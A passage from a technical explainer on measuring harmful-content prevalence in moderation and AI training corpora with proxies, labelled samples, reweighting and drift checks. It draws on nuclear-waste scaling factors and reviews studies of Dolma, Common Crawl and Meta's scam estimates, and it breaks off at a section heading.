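The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) used an early replay to show why literal accuracy is a poor measure. The data were 1.7 million comments from news sites, each rated by at least ten people. A comment counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic, and about 100,000 comments, or 5.9%, met that standard.

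A filter built from ten keywords removed about 57,000 comments, with a precision of 58% and a recall of only 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 94%.

Estimating recall requires labels for comments that the filter let through, of which 4.1% were toxic in this dataset. Wei and colleagues calculated how many labels it would take to estimate that share to within 20% or 10% of its value, with 95% confidence:

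| How the labelled comments were chosen | Labels for a recall interval of 28.9% to 37.9% | Labels for a recall interval of 30.8% to 35.2% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,247 | 8,986 |
| In groups, using a classifier based on single words | 1,242 | 4,965 |
| In groups, using RoBERTa, a small language model | 940 | 3,758 |

For the last two rows, they scored the remaining comments with a classifier and sorted them into eight equal groups by score. They labelled 50 comments in each group and used the results to allocate the other labels, as in Neyman allocation. Before calculating each group's variation, they added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one, so a group with no toxic comments among its first 50 could still receive more labels.

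Grouping by RoBERTa's scores saved 58% of the labels, or about 1,300. That figure doesn't count the labelled comments needed to train the classifier. Wei and colleagues set aside 100,000 for this and used about 11,000. Grouping therefore saves labels overall only if a suitable classifier already exists or the platform can reuse a newly trained one many times. The intervals also take the number of toxic comments the filter removed as known, but a platform would have to estimate it from more labels.

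The researchers then tried the method on six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left in place. Grouping by the scores of a classifier trained on a different community reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The reduction was smaller than in the replay, but it suggests that a classifier trained on one community can still help to choose a sample from another.

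The Reddit study had no labels for removed comments because their text was incomplete. Wei and colleagues therefore assumed that every removal was correct and called the resulting recall an upper bound. It was 84% for a legal advice forum, but moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of the removed comments had been a personal attack, recall would have been about 34%.

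The comment replay measures how much labelling is needed, but it doesn't test coverage. Wei and colleagues derived the number of labels from a normal approximation and did not count how often the resulting intervals contained the true recall.

### Replays that test the intervals

In 2026, Gao and colleagues tested coverage on six translation datasets in which people had scored every system's output on every item. The target was the average difference in human score between two translation systems. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they kept the human scores for 20 to 200 items and hid them for another 800.

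One proxy, GEMBA, prompts a large language model to score translations. Intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals, which used human scores to correct GEMBA's, contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. They were also narrower than intervals from the human scores alone, so the proxy reduced the number of human scores needed without making the intervals unreliable.

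Ma and Candès ran their X-ray replay 500 times at each budget, labelling between 10% and 20% of the images. Here too, coverage stayed close to its intended level, and their method needed up to two thirds fewer labels than random labelling without a model.

These results support the formulas for fairly large samples of common properties. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test could be unreliable when there were few labels. In simulations with frequent extreme values, two equal systems tested as different more often than the intended 5% of the time, partly because a small sample gives an unstable estimate of the variance. Rare content causes the same problem even in large samples, because few of the labels are hits.

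### Checking the labelled sample before correcting

Replays draw the labelled items at random, but in practice many labels come from somewhere less convenient, such as a queue of items that users have reported. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a framework and software package from Meta that checks for this before applying any correction. It works in stages:

- Does the labelled sample represent the population? If not, can weights fix it?
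- Does the proxy agree with the reference label on individual items?
- Does the proxy give the right total or average?

A last stage compares the relation between proxy and target across several datasets.

The representativity check compares the labelled sample with the population on features known for every item, such as an account's age. The usual measure is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a result below 0.1 counts as negligible. If the gap is larger, the software reweights the labelled items:

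weight = share of such items in the population / share of such items in the labelled sample

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 accounts, including 8,000 that users had reported. Half of the reported accounts and 1% of the other 2,000 are scams, so scams make up about 40% of the labelled sample. If users have reported only 2% of all accounts, each reported account gets a weight of 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 and each unreported one a weight of 0.98/0.2 = 4.9. The weighted share of scams is about 2%.

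This works only if the labelled accounts in each group resemble the unlabelled ones. If reviewers checked unreported accounts only when something looked suspicious, 1% is too high for that group, and weighting by reporting status won't correct it. Reweighting also reduces Kish's effective sample size to about 2,100, because the 8,000 reported accounts get very little weight.

Once the sample is as representative as weights can make it, the software tests the proxy on individual items. If only half of the accounts that score 0.8 are scams, a fitted curve can convert that score to 0.5. But a different proxy is necessary if the current one ranks scams below ordinary accounts, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

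### The scam estimates at Meta

Meta used the framework to estimate what share of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform were scams. About 42,000 accounts had both an expert label and proxy labels. They came from a review queue that contained too many flagged accounts and too few harmless ones to be representative. Proxy A was a larger-scale human review, and proxies B and C were classifiers built on large language models. Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures to protect confidential data but kept their relative sizes and the conclusions.

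| Estimate | Share of accounts that are scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, unweighted | 31.9% |
| Expert labels, reweighted to the population | 3.0% |
| Proxy A, uncorrected | 13.9% |
| Proxy A, corrected with the unweighted labels | 10.7% |

The correction barely helped because it subtracted proxy A's average error in the review queue, which was much smaller than its error across all accounts. Going by the table, proxy A's estimate was about three points too high in the queue (about 35%, against the experts' 31.9%) and about eleven points too high across all accounts (13.9%, against 3.0%). The correction would be unbiased for a random sample, but this sample came from the queue.

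Proxy A agreed strongly with the experts on the unweighted accounts. After reweighting, its recall was only 17%, compared with 32% for proxy B and 30% for proxy C. If 3.0% of accounts are scams and proxy A marks 13.9% of all accounts with 17% recall, it also marks about 14% of the harmless accounts, which makes it barely better than guessing. Meta rejected all three proxies and began building one that combines several signals.

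The 3.0% figure is itself an uncertain estimate. The weights varied so much that the labelled sample failed the effective-sample-size check, which means a small number of accounts largely determine the result. The reweighted recall figures depend on the same weights. The evidence that the proxies are bad is therefore weaker than it looks. Rejecting them was still reasonable, because there is no good evidence that they work.

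When weighting fails, Darmon and colleagues recommend collecting labels where they are scarce, limiting the claim to the well-covered part of the population, or reporting a range under different assumptions. A small random sample could settle much of the scam question. Experts would expect to find about 15 scams among 500 random accounts if the true share is 3.0%, and about 54 if it is 10.7%. The 42,000 labels from the queue can't distinguish the two as reliably.

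### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Darmon and colleagues also argue against correcting a proxy that is already good enough. Let s be the standard error of the correction and V the variance from running the proxy on a limited number of items. The mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error, is:

uncorrected estimate: bias² + V

corrected estimate: V + s²

The correction helps only if the bias is larger than s. If the proxy has no bias, correcting it just adds s² to the expected squared error. More labels make s smaller, so a correction is most likely to make the estimate worse when there are few labels.

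The basic correction can need many labels before it improves on the raw count. The chemist's list flags 1 million documents, about 680,000 too many. With 100 random labels, the correction has a standard error of about 850,000, so the raw count has the smaller mean squared error even though it is about three times the true number. The correction has the smaller error once there are more than about 155 labels.

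One reply is that analysts can tune the correction with the weight λ. If the chemist knew the best λ for her corpus, using it would lower the break-even point to about 50 labels. But reducing λ moves the estimate toward the labels-only result, and no value of λ reproduces the uncorrected proxy estimate. When a proxy is unbiased, the tuned estimate is still noisier than the proxy's average over the whole corpus, so the claim still holds.

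An analyst could instead shrink the correction itself by subtracting only a fraction c of the estimated bias. The mean squared error is then V + (1 − c)² × bias² + c² × s², which is smallest when:

c = bias² / (bias² + s²)

With this c, the estimate is better than both the uncorrected and the fully corrected one whenever the bias is not zero. For example, if the bias equals s, then c is one half, and the part of the error that depends on the correction falls by half. But c depends on the true bias, which the analyst has to estimate from the same few labels.

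Deciding whether a proxy is "adequate" has the same problem. At the break-even point, a standard test would detect the bias only about 17% of the time. An analyst who skips the correction because she found no significant bias will often publish a narrow interval around a wrong number. That interval would mislead readers, but mean squared error doesn't account for this. For a published total, the unbiased correction and its wide interval are safer. Skipping the correction makes sense only when other evidence, such as a large earlier check on the same corpus, shows that the bias is small.

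### Disagreement between reviewers

Everything so far treats the reference labels as correct. Wei and colleagues had two people label the same 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks, and they agreed on 96. Most comments are harmless, so two careless reviewers would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

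Here kappa was 0.69, which implies that the two people would agree about 87% of the time by chance. These figures are consistent with both people marking the same five comments as attacks and each marking two that the other did not. They would then agree on only five of the nine comments that either marked.

Agreement would also be 96%, with the same kappa, if one reviewer marked nine comments and the other marked five of those nine. The first reviewer would then estimate the share of attacks at 9% and the second at 5%. Investigators who want a total should therefore report each reviewer's total as well as the agreement between reviewers.

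A majority vote reduces independent mistakes. If three reviewers each wrongly mark 1% of harmless documents, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority wrongly marks about 0.03%. Among the chemist's 99 million unflagged documents, that is still equivalent to about 29,500 false hits, more than the 19,800 documents the list really missed. Voting helps even less if the reviewers all misread the same passages.

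Pinterest compares its model's labels with the majority of three human labels before it launches a measurement. Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates from a convenient test set can be misleading, because mistakes may be more common on risky or widely seen items. Pinterest's daily human checks avoid this problem because they use a random part of the measured sample. When experts review the model's false positives, they usually find borderline material rather than plainly harmless posts. A test set of clear-cut cases would contain few such items, so it would make the false positive rate look too low.

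### Judges that share the proxy's blind spots

A model judge may fail on the same documents as the proxy. Suppose half of the 19,800 documents that the keyword list missed use coded language that the judge doesn't recognise either. A large random sample of unflagged documents would then give an estimate of about 9,900 misses and 97% recall, when true recall is 94%. More judge labels would only narrow the interval around 97%.

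False alarms shared by the list and the judge also distort the estimated total. If the judge accepts 10% of the harmless documents that the list flags, perhaps because news reports also name nerve agents, the estimate rises by 70,000 documents. The shared error also makes the list look more precise than it is, raising its measured precision from 30% to 37%.

The risk is greatest when the proxy is a small classifier trained on the judge's labels, because it can learn the judge's mistakes too.

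Experts can look for errors that the proxy and the judge share by relabelling a random sample of the judge's decisions. The sample has to include documents on which the two agree, because reviewing only disagreements can't uncover a mistake that both make. If a chemist finds nothing hazardous in 3,000 random documents that neither one marked, then by the rule of three the chemist still can't rule out about 99,000 hazardous ones among 99 million.

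## How the ratio changes when the data change

A proxy ratio that passes every check on one corpus can still be wrong for the next, because the relation between the proxy and the target property can change. *Drift* is a change in this relation after the investigator has set the ratio.

The ratio can change because hazardous text becomes more or less common, because harmless text changes so that the proxy flags more or less of it, or because people start to write hazardous text differently. The examples below apply each change separately to the chemist's corpus of 100 million documents. In that corpus, 319,800 documents are hazardous and the keyword list flags 1 million, so the ratio is 0.32.

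### When hazardous text becomes rarer

Suppose the number of hazardous documents halves to 159,900, while the list's recall stays at 93.8% and its false positive rate at 0.70%. The list now flags 150,000 hazardous documents instead of 300,000. It still flags about 701,000 harmless ones, because the amount of harmless text has hardly changed. The ratio of hazardous documents to flagged documents falls from 0.32 to 159,900/851,000, or 0.19. Anyone still using the old ratio would estimate 272,000 hazardous documents, 70% too many.

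The ratio depends on prevalence in this way:

proxy ratio = prevalence / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

If the false positive rate were zero, the ratio would always be 1/recall, whatever the prevalence. The more false positives there are among the flagged documents, the more the ratio changes with prevalence. This is mostly not a problem for nickel-63 and cobalt-60, because a reactor that produces half as much of one usually produces about half as much of the other.

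An old ratio therefore makes trends look smaller than they are. When the amount of hazardous text halves, the estimate falls by only 15%, and when it doubles, the estimate rises by only 30%. If all the hazardous documents disappeared, the list would still flag about 702,000 harmless ones, and the old ratio would put the number of hazardous documents at 225,000.

The error-rate correction avoids this mistake by subtracting the expected false alarms first. Here it gives (0.851% − 0.702%)/(93.8% − 0.702%), or 0.16%, which matches the correct count of 159,900 documents.

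### When harmless text changes

Now suppose a new corpus of the same size contains many more news reports about nerve agents. The list flags 2 million documents, of which 15% are hazardous, and the miss rate is still 0.02%. The true total is:

2,000,000 × 0.15 + 98,000,000 × 0.0002 = 319,600

The old ratio gives 639,600, twice the true number. If the analyst uses the old false positive rate, the error-rate correction gives an even worse estimate, about 1.39 million, because it attributes all the extra flagged documents to an increase in hazardous text.

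Labeling a few flagged documents can show which kind of change has happened, which is impossible to tell from the number flagged. If hazardous text really had risen to 1.39 million documents, about 65 of 100 random flagged documents would be hazardous, compared with only about 15 in this corpus.

### When people write differently

People who share hazardous text may start using code words to avoid filters. Suppose the original corpus still has 319,800 hazardous documents, but half of the 300,000 that the list used to flag now use terms that aren't on it. The list then flags 850,000 documents, 150,000 of them hazardous, and its recall falls to 47%.

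| Change | Hazardous documents | Flagged documents | Precision | Miss rate | Estimate from old ratio | Estimate from old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 319,800 | 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.02% | 319,800 | 319,800 |
| Hazardous text halves | 159,900 | 851,000 | 18% | 0.01% | 272,000 | 159,900 |
| More harmless text about nerve agents | 319,600 | 2,000,000 | 15% | 0.02% | 639,600 | 1,394,000 |
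| Half of the caught text adopts code words | 319,800 | 850,000 | 18% | 0.17% | 272,000 | 159,000 |

If an analyst examines only flagged documents, a switch to coded language looks almost exactly like a fall in hazardous text. The flagged count and the precision are nearly the same in both cases, so each method gives nearly the same estimate for both. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would differ, with about 17 hazardous documents if people had adopted code words and about one if hazardous text had become rarer.

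The proxy itself can also change. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies toxicity classifiers whose input is another model's numerical representation of a text. Even a small update to that model can break the classifier without any visible error. The paper recommends retraining the classifier after every update and warns against relying only on its confidence scores to detect failures. An analyst estimating totals can avoid the problem by keeping every part of the proxy fixed or by calculating a new ratio whenever any part changes.

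### Scaling factors over decades

Some scaling factors hardly change. The IAEA reports that at one American boiling water reactor, the ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60 in water clean-up resins stayed about constant for more than 20 years, even though the plant reduced its use of cobalt and changed its water chemistry. Japanese engineers found similar stability over about 30 years by sampling waste that plants had stored since they opened. An analyst could check the stability of a text proxy in a similar way, by labelling samples from archived crawls.

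Damaged fuel can greatly change ratios. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored a study of changes such as fuel damage, long shutdowns and new additives in the cooling water. Researchers collected laboratory results from at least three years before and three years after each change. They compared the geometric means of the two periods, using the combined scatter to test for a difference at the 95% level.

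After a serious fuel failure at one boiling water reactor, the ratio of strontium-90 to cobalt-60 changed tenfold in the clean-up resins, fivefold in dry waste and threefold in the condensate system, but did not change in one other waste stream. The ratio of plutonium-239 to cobalt-60 changed at most twofold in any stream. A plant may therefore need new ratios for only some of its waste after a fuel failure.

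EPRI also found that ordinary scatter often hides a change in the ratio. Suppose the ratios have a geometric standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier examples. With ten samples before a change and ten after it, a standard test would almost always detect a tenfold shift but would detect a doubling only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take about 40 samples from each period.

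Scatter in the data may have hidden a change at German plants too. Some began using mixed oxide fuel in 1986. This fuel contains plutonium from the start, so engineers expected more of the heavy elements in the waste, but any difference was within the usual scatter.

The effect of a change is also often delayed, especially in parts of the plant farther from the reactor's main cooling circuit. Samples taken soon after a fuel failure could still have the old ratio even though later waste will have a different one. Text could have a similar delay, because a new crawl can include many pages written years earlier.

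Japan's plants fall into three groups according to the number and severity of their fuel failures. Severity matters because a small defect mainly releases material from the gap between the fuel and its cladding, while a serious one also releases material from the fuel itself. These two sources contain different proportions of caesium-137 and the nuclides that engineers estimate from it. Within a group, the ratio should stay about the same as long as the plants' fuel performance doesn't change.

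The evidence is mixed on whether water chemistry changes the ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60. Lindgren, Pettersson and Wiborgh (2007), in a report for Sweden's nuclear waste company, list resin measurements from Swedish boiling water reactors. The geometric mean ratio was about 0.03 in four samples from reactors that added hydrogen to their water and 0.22 in four samples from reactors that did not. But an earlier American study found that the ratio stayed constant over twelve years that included a switch to adding hydrogen. The American study is better suited to showing the effect of a change because it followed the ratio over time, whereas the Swedish reactors may differ in other ways, such as how much cobalt their parts contain.

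A factor can change because of new measurements, even if the waste has not changed. In 1998, Swedish researchers chose a nickel-63 factor of 0.2 for both main reactor types. Lindgren and colleagues replaced it with 0.08 for boiling water reactors and 4 for pressurised water reactors, mainly because they had new measurements on resins. They based the twentyfold increase for pressurised water reactors on three samples.

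### Drift from radioactive decay

Radioactive decay changes the ratio at a known rate. With half-lives of 5.3 years for cobalt-60 and 100 years for nickel-63, the ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60 after t years is:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × 2^(t/5.3 − t/100)

After ten years, the ratio is about 3.5 times its starting value. An engineer who applied the ratio for fresh waste to a ten-year-old drum would therefore underestimate its nickel-63 by about 70%.

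The correction is easy when all the waste in a container is the same age, but harder when a plant has filled a tank over many years. If the plant added fresh waste at a constant rate for ten years, the ratio in the mixture would be only about 1.7 times the starting value. Correcting the tank as if all its waste were ten years old would then overestimate the nickel-63 by a factor of two.

An analyst can use page dates to group text documents, but needs new labels to measure how the ratio differs between dates.

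### Text from other times and places

Text proxies can fail on new sources, such as old documents. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, studied Common Corpus, a public-domain training corpus made up largely of books and periodicals. Most of its texts come from the 18th and 19th centuries, and many are scans that software has converted to text, often with errors.

When tested on these documents, a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text worked very poorly. It tended to give high scores to passages with many capital letters, and it overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists had similar problems. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal, so every match for that word would have been a false alarm.

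Arnett and colleagues responded by training a new classifier for this kind of text. They had Llama 3.1, a language model, label two million samples from 13 collections in nine languages, then trained the classifier on about 640,000 of them. They checked Llama's labels against human labels on only 15 passages. They also found that Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence. The new classifier may therefore repeat some of the old one's mistakes on war reporting, and 15 passages are too few to measure how often.

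They also left out many harmless samples during training, because harmless text greatly outnumbered toxic text. This helps a classifier learn to recognise rare content, but it raises the prevalence of toxic text in the sample. Measuring the classifier's precision on such a sample would overstate its precision on the whole corpus, for the same reason that the ratio changes when hazardous text becomes rarer.

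Shorter gaps in time can matter too. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, reports that, in earlier studies, hate-speech classifiers consistently performed much worse on text written long before or after their training data. A drop in overall performance doesn't show whether estimates of the total would become too high or too low, because that depends on whether the classifier produces more false alarms or misses more hateful text.

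Testing a proxy on data similar to its training data can miss such failures. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a text-analysis competition that included classifying records of language models' work as safe or unsafe. One trained classifier scored 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data, but 0.448 on the competition's test data. A simpler method, which used a language model to judge whether the user's request was harmful and a list of phrases to detect refusals in the response, scored 0.640 on the test data. Proxies based on what makes an item safe or unsafe may stay more accurate on new data than proxies that learn the style of a particular dataset, but one competition is limited evidence.

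Detectors of machine-written text can also fail when the data change. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a strong detector on kinds of writing absent from its training data. The detector still scored well on a common measure of how well it ranked machine-written text above human text, but at a practical threshold it labelled most of the human text as machine-written. In a collection where 10% of documents were machine-written, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag more than 45% of all documents. Adding training data from more sources did not fully solve the problem.

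Prevalence varies by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, with every language weighted equally. This average doesn't describe what users see in the languages with more hate speech. English has a large share of the tweets but a relatively low prevalence, so adding English text to a corpus can lower its overall prevalence even if prevalence within each language stays the same. The study's intervals cover sampling error in a single snapshot, not changes from day to day.

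### Sampling again on a schedule

The most direct response to drift is to take new samples. In the IAEA survey, countries did this at very different intervals:

| Country | Interval for reviewing or updating factors |
|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | Every year |
| United States | Every year or every fuel cycle (12–18 months), and after a significant plant change |
| Spain | Every 2 years |
| South Korea | Every 2 years, and after an incident or significant plant change |
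| Lithuania | Every 3–4 years, and after a significant change in the ratio of cobalt-60 to caesium-137 |
| Slovenia | Every 4 years |
| Belgium | Every 5 years, to test a theoretical model |
| United Kingdom | Every 5–6 years |
| Sweden | Every 10 years, with periodic sampling |

With a fixed schedule, a change just after a review can affect the estimates until the next one. A review that uses only a few measurements may also miss the change. Spanish engineers, for example, collect at least three new values and compare them with the old data. If the values are similar, they keep the factor. Otherwise, they remove old measurements, add the new ones and recalculate the factor.

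Three new samples can reveal only a large change. If there are 20 old measurements and the geometric standard deviation is 3, the new geometric mean would have to differ from the old one by a factor of about four for the difference to be significant in a standard test.

At a minute per document, the chemist can label 100 flagged documents in less than two hours, so she can do it often. If precision had fallen from 30% to 15%, a standard test would detect the change more than 90% of the time. Labelling 10,000 unflagged documents takes about 167 hours, so she might do that only once a year and could miss a switch to coded language for up to a year.

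### Reacting to events

An analyst can also take new samples after an event that is likely to change the ratio. For a nuclear plant, this might be a fuel failure or the replacement of major components. For a corpus, it might be a new source of documents or a change in the filters that remove duplicates and low-quality pages. Sampling after such events can detect a change sooner than sampling on a fixed schedule, but only if the analyst knows about the event and expects it to matter.

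Under Lithuania's rule, engineers revise the scaling factors when the ratio of cobalt-60 to caesium-137 changes significantly, even if no one has noticed an event. They can monitor this ratio from outside a drum, without laboratory work.

An analyst could do something similar with text by comparing two proxies, such as a keyword list and a small classifier. If one starts to flag many more documents and the other does not, something has probably changed. Neither proxy requires new reference labels, so the analyst can repeat the comparison on every new crawl. The comparison can't detect a change that affects both proxies equally, such as a new code word that neither flags.

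Monitoring only flagged documents can miss a very large change. Suppose the number of hazardous documents in the chemist's corpus doubles to 639,600, but half of those the list would once have caught now use code words that it misses. The list still flags about 1 million documents, and its precision is still 30%, so the old ratio still gives an estimate of about 320,000, half the true number. Labeling every flagged document would not reveal the error, but a random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would, because it would contain about 34 hazardous ones instead of 2.

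### Combining old and new labels

When new samples arrive, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the old ones. Combining all the data gives a more precise estimate if the ratio is stable, but the old data make the estimate worse if the ratio has changed.

Bayesian updating starts with a probability distribution based on earlier data and revises it as new data arrive. *A Bayesian framework to update scaling factors for radioactive waste characterization* (Zaffora, Demeyer and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method and tests it on waste from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

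A simple version for text shows the main difficulty. Suppose the chemist found 300 hazardous documents among 1,000 flagged ones in the old corpus. In the new corpus with more news reports, she labels 100 flagged documents and finds 15. If w is the weight of each old label relative to a new one, the updated precision is approximately:

precision = (w × 300 + 15) / (w × 1,000 + 100)

With w = 1, the estimated precision is 29%, almost twice the true 15%. Multiplying it by the 2 million flagged documents gives about 573,000 hazardous documents, when the correct number is 300,000. After ten new batches with the same results, the estimated precision would still be 22.5%.

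Giving old labels less weight makes the estimate respond faster to a change. With w = 0.05, the first new batch lowers the estimated precision to 20%. But if precision had stayed at 30%, the standard error would be about 3.1 percentage points with w = 0.05 and 1.4 points with w = 1. The best weight depends on how fast the ratio changes, which the analyst may not know. Testing whether old and new labels agree before combining them is safer, although a small new sample can miss a real difference.

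Updating also depends on where the new labels come from. If they all come from flagged documents, the estimated precision will eventually be right, but the estimated miss rate will never change.

### Separate ratios for each source

Separate ratios can correct for a change in the mix of sources without new labels. Suppose half of the 1 million flagged documents are forum posts with a ratio of 0.54, and half are news articles with a ratio of 0.10. The overall ratio is 0.32. A new corpus has 500,000 flagged forum posts and 1.5 million flagged news articles. The overall ratio gives 640,000 hazardous documents, but the separate ratios give:

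500,000 × 0.54 + 1,500,000 × 0.10 = 420,000

Using a separate ratio for each source works only if those ratios stay the same. If forum users adopt code words, the forum ratio will be wrong. The method also has no ratio for a source that wasn't in the old corpus. Using a ratio from a similar source is risky. The IAEA advises against relying on published scaling factors for numerical estimates unless someone has sampled and checked the plant's own waste stream.

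### Regression across past datasets

An investigator with several labelled datasets can measure how much the relation between proxy and target varies among them. Meta's proxymate software does this by treating each dataset as one point and fitting a straight line:

target average = a + b × proxy average + error

Datasets with more precise estimates get more weight when the line is fitted. The investigator can then use the line to predict the target in a new dataset, and the spread of the points around it helps determine how wide the prediction interval should be.

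If past corpora differed only in prevalence, this regression would reproduce the error-rate correction. The flagged share would rise linearly with prevalence, so the analyst could estimate prevalence from it without knowing the proxy's recall or false positive rate. For the keyword list, the slope b would be about 1.07 and the intercept a about −0.75 percentage points.

In practice, the false positive rate would also vary. If it had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across corpora, the predicted prevalence would have a standard error of at least about 0.3 points, almost as large as the 0.32% prevalence in the chemist's corpus. The regression would show that the proxy can't give a useful estimate for a new corpus without new labels.

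Darmon and colleagues describe a more successful use at Meta. A financial-risk team wanted to know how experiments affected unpaid bills, but the results took more than 60 days to become clear. The team used a model to predict them immediately and compared the predicted and actual effects in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The slope was 0.98, and the relation did not vary detectably between experiments. (As in the scam case, Meta altered the published numbers.)

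Even so, predicting each comparison from the others gave an average error of 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of one comparison. The predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Meta therefore uses the proxy to judge whether an effect is positive or negative, and waits for the actual results when it needs the precise size.

Darmon and colleagues consider this method's results unreliable with fewer than five datasets. They find that the fitted values are typically stable with ten or more. Because the usual intervals can be too narrow with up to about 30 datasets, they recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole datasets in that range. Labelling 11,000 documents in each of ten corpora would take the chemist more than 1,800 hours.

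When the relation varies unpredictably between datasets, the software can widen the interval but can't correct the estimate. Even the wider interval is reliable only if the new dataset is similar to the earlier ones. A regression fitted to ten crawls of modern web pages would not give a reliable interval for a collection of scanned 19th-century newspapers.

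## Published estimates of hazardous text in training corpora

Several research groups have looked for harmful text in real training corpora. Their estimates range from about one document in 2,000 to one in 20, largely because the groups defined and counted harmful text differently.

Nikolaev and Mattheis searched Dolma for extremist text. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, examined Common Crawl and two filtered versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored documents from Dolma 3, a newer corpus in the same series as Dolma. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used lists of terms to search the Apertus training data. The table compares the studies.

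| Corpus | Documents | Proxy | Reference label | Did anyone check unflagged documents? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 200,000 | Four prompted language models | GPT-4o mini for flagged documents, an expert for 30 of them | No | About 0.05% extremist or hateful |
| Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb | 3 million | GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | Two experts, for 491 pages | Only among the 491 pages | 2.1% to 4.1% harmful |
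| Dolma 3 | About 1.1 billion | Small trained classifier | Claude Opus 4.6, for about 2,000 flagged documents | No | 4.7% harmful |
| Apertus data | About 7 billion | Lists of terms | None | No | 2.96 million English documents with a listed chemical term |

None of the four groups labelled a random sample of unflagged documents, so the number of harmful documents they missed is unknown.

### Extremist text in Dolma

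Dolma has about 5 billion documents, not counting computer code. Nikolaev and Mattheis drew 200,000 of them in one pass by *reservoir sampling*, which keeps a fixed number of documents and randomly replaces some of them as new ones arrive. Every document is equally likely to be in the final sample.

The four models classified the documents using each of the three definitions separately, and then using all three in one prompt. A consistent model should flag at least as many documents under the combined prompt as under any one definition. Llama 3.3 failed this test, flagging 1,356 documents under one definition but only 1,262 under all three.

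GPT-4o mini rechecked the combined results and confirmed 217 of Gemma 4's 390 documents and 280 of Llama's 1,262. Mattheis read 30 texts and classed 16 as extremist or hateful. If about half of the roughly 200 confirmed documents are really extremist or hateful, the sample contains about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000.

At that rate, Dolma would contain about 2.5 million such documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis claim only "hundreds of thousands", which would still be true if they had overcounted tenfold.

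The 30 texts contribute more uncertainty than the sample of 200,000. If the count of 100 documents were exact, sampling error would give a range of 2.0 to 3.0 million for the whole corpus. But 16 hits in 30 texts are compatible with a true share from 34% to 72%. Applying those limits to Gemma's 217 confirmed documents gives a range of 1.9 to 3.9 million.

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they did not recheck the documents that the models had discarded. Gemma discarded about 199,600, so even a tiny miss rate could greatly change the total:

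| Miss rate | Missed documents in the sample | Total with the 100 found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 110 | 91% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 500 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

In the published counts, GPT-4o mini confirmed 63 more of Llama's documents as extremist than of Gemma's, so Gemma must have discarded at least 63 documents that GPT-4o mini classified as extremist. By GPT-4o mini's standard, Gemma's recall was therefore at most 78%. Any extremist documents that all four models missed would lower it further.

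Nikolaev and Mattheis decided against checking a random sample of the discarded documents because extremist text is so rare that a small sample would probably contain none. But if an expert read about 6,000 discarded texts and found no extremist text, the rule of three would put the number the models had missed below 100. That is a lot for one person to read, especially since some of the texts run to four pages, but that result would have ruled out the worst cases in the table.

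They also checked whether a list of websites could have found the same material. The 16 extremist or hateful texts each came from a different site. Most of the openly extremist sites had only one document in the whole sample, and other texts were comments on message boards and general information sites. A list of known extremist sites would therefore have low recall, and blocking every site that hosts such comments would remove a lot of harmless text.

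### Text about a harm and text that is harmful

A page on suicide prevention and a page that encourages suicide share many words. Mendu and colleagues call pages that discuss a harm *topical* and pages that promote or assist one *toxic*. They apply this distinction to five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

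GPT-4o labeled a million pages from each corpus. The table gives the share of pages with each label, and the last two columns cover only toxic pages.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: self-inflicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Which corpus has the largest share of hazardous text depends on the definition of hazardous. Common Crawl has the largest share of toxic pages, slightly ahead of FineWeb. If we instead count every page that discusses a harm, the share is at least 10.6% in FineWeb and at most 7.5% in Common Crawl.

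Filtering explains part of this. C4 and FineWeb exclude pages with certain sexual and hateful words, which reduces the amount of pornography. Their quality filters also remove many shopping pages, so news, health and law pages make up a larger share of what remains. These pages often discuss harms without promoting them, so an analyst who used harm-related keywords as a proxy could easily conclude that filtering had made the corpus more dangerous.

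### How accurate the labels were

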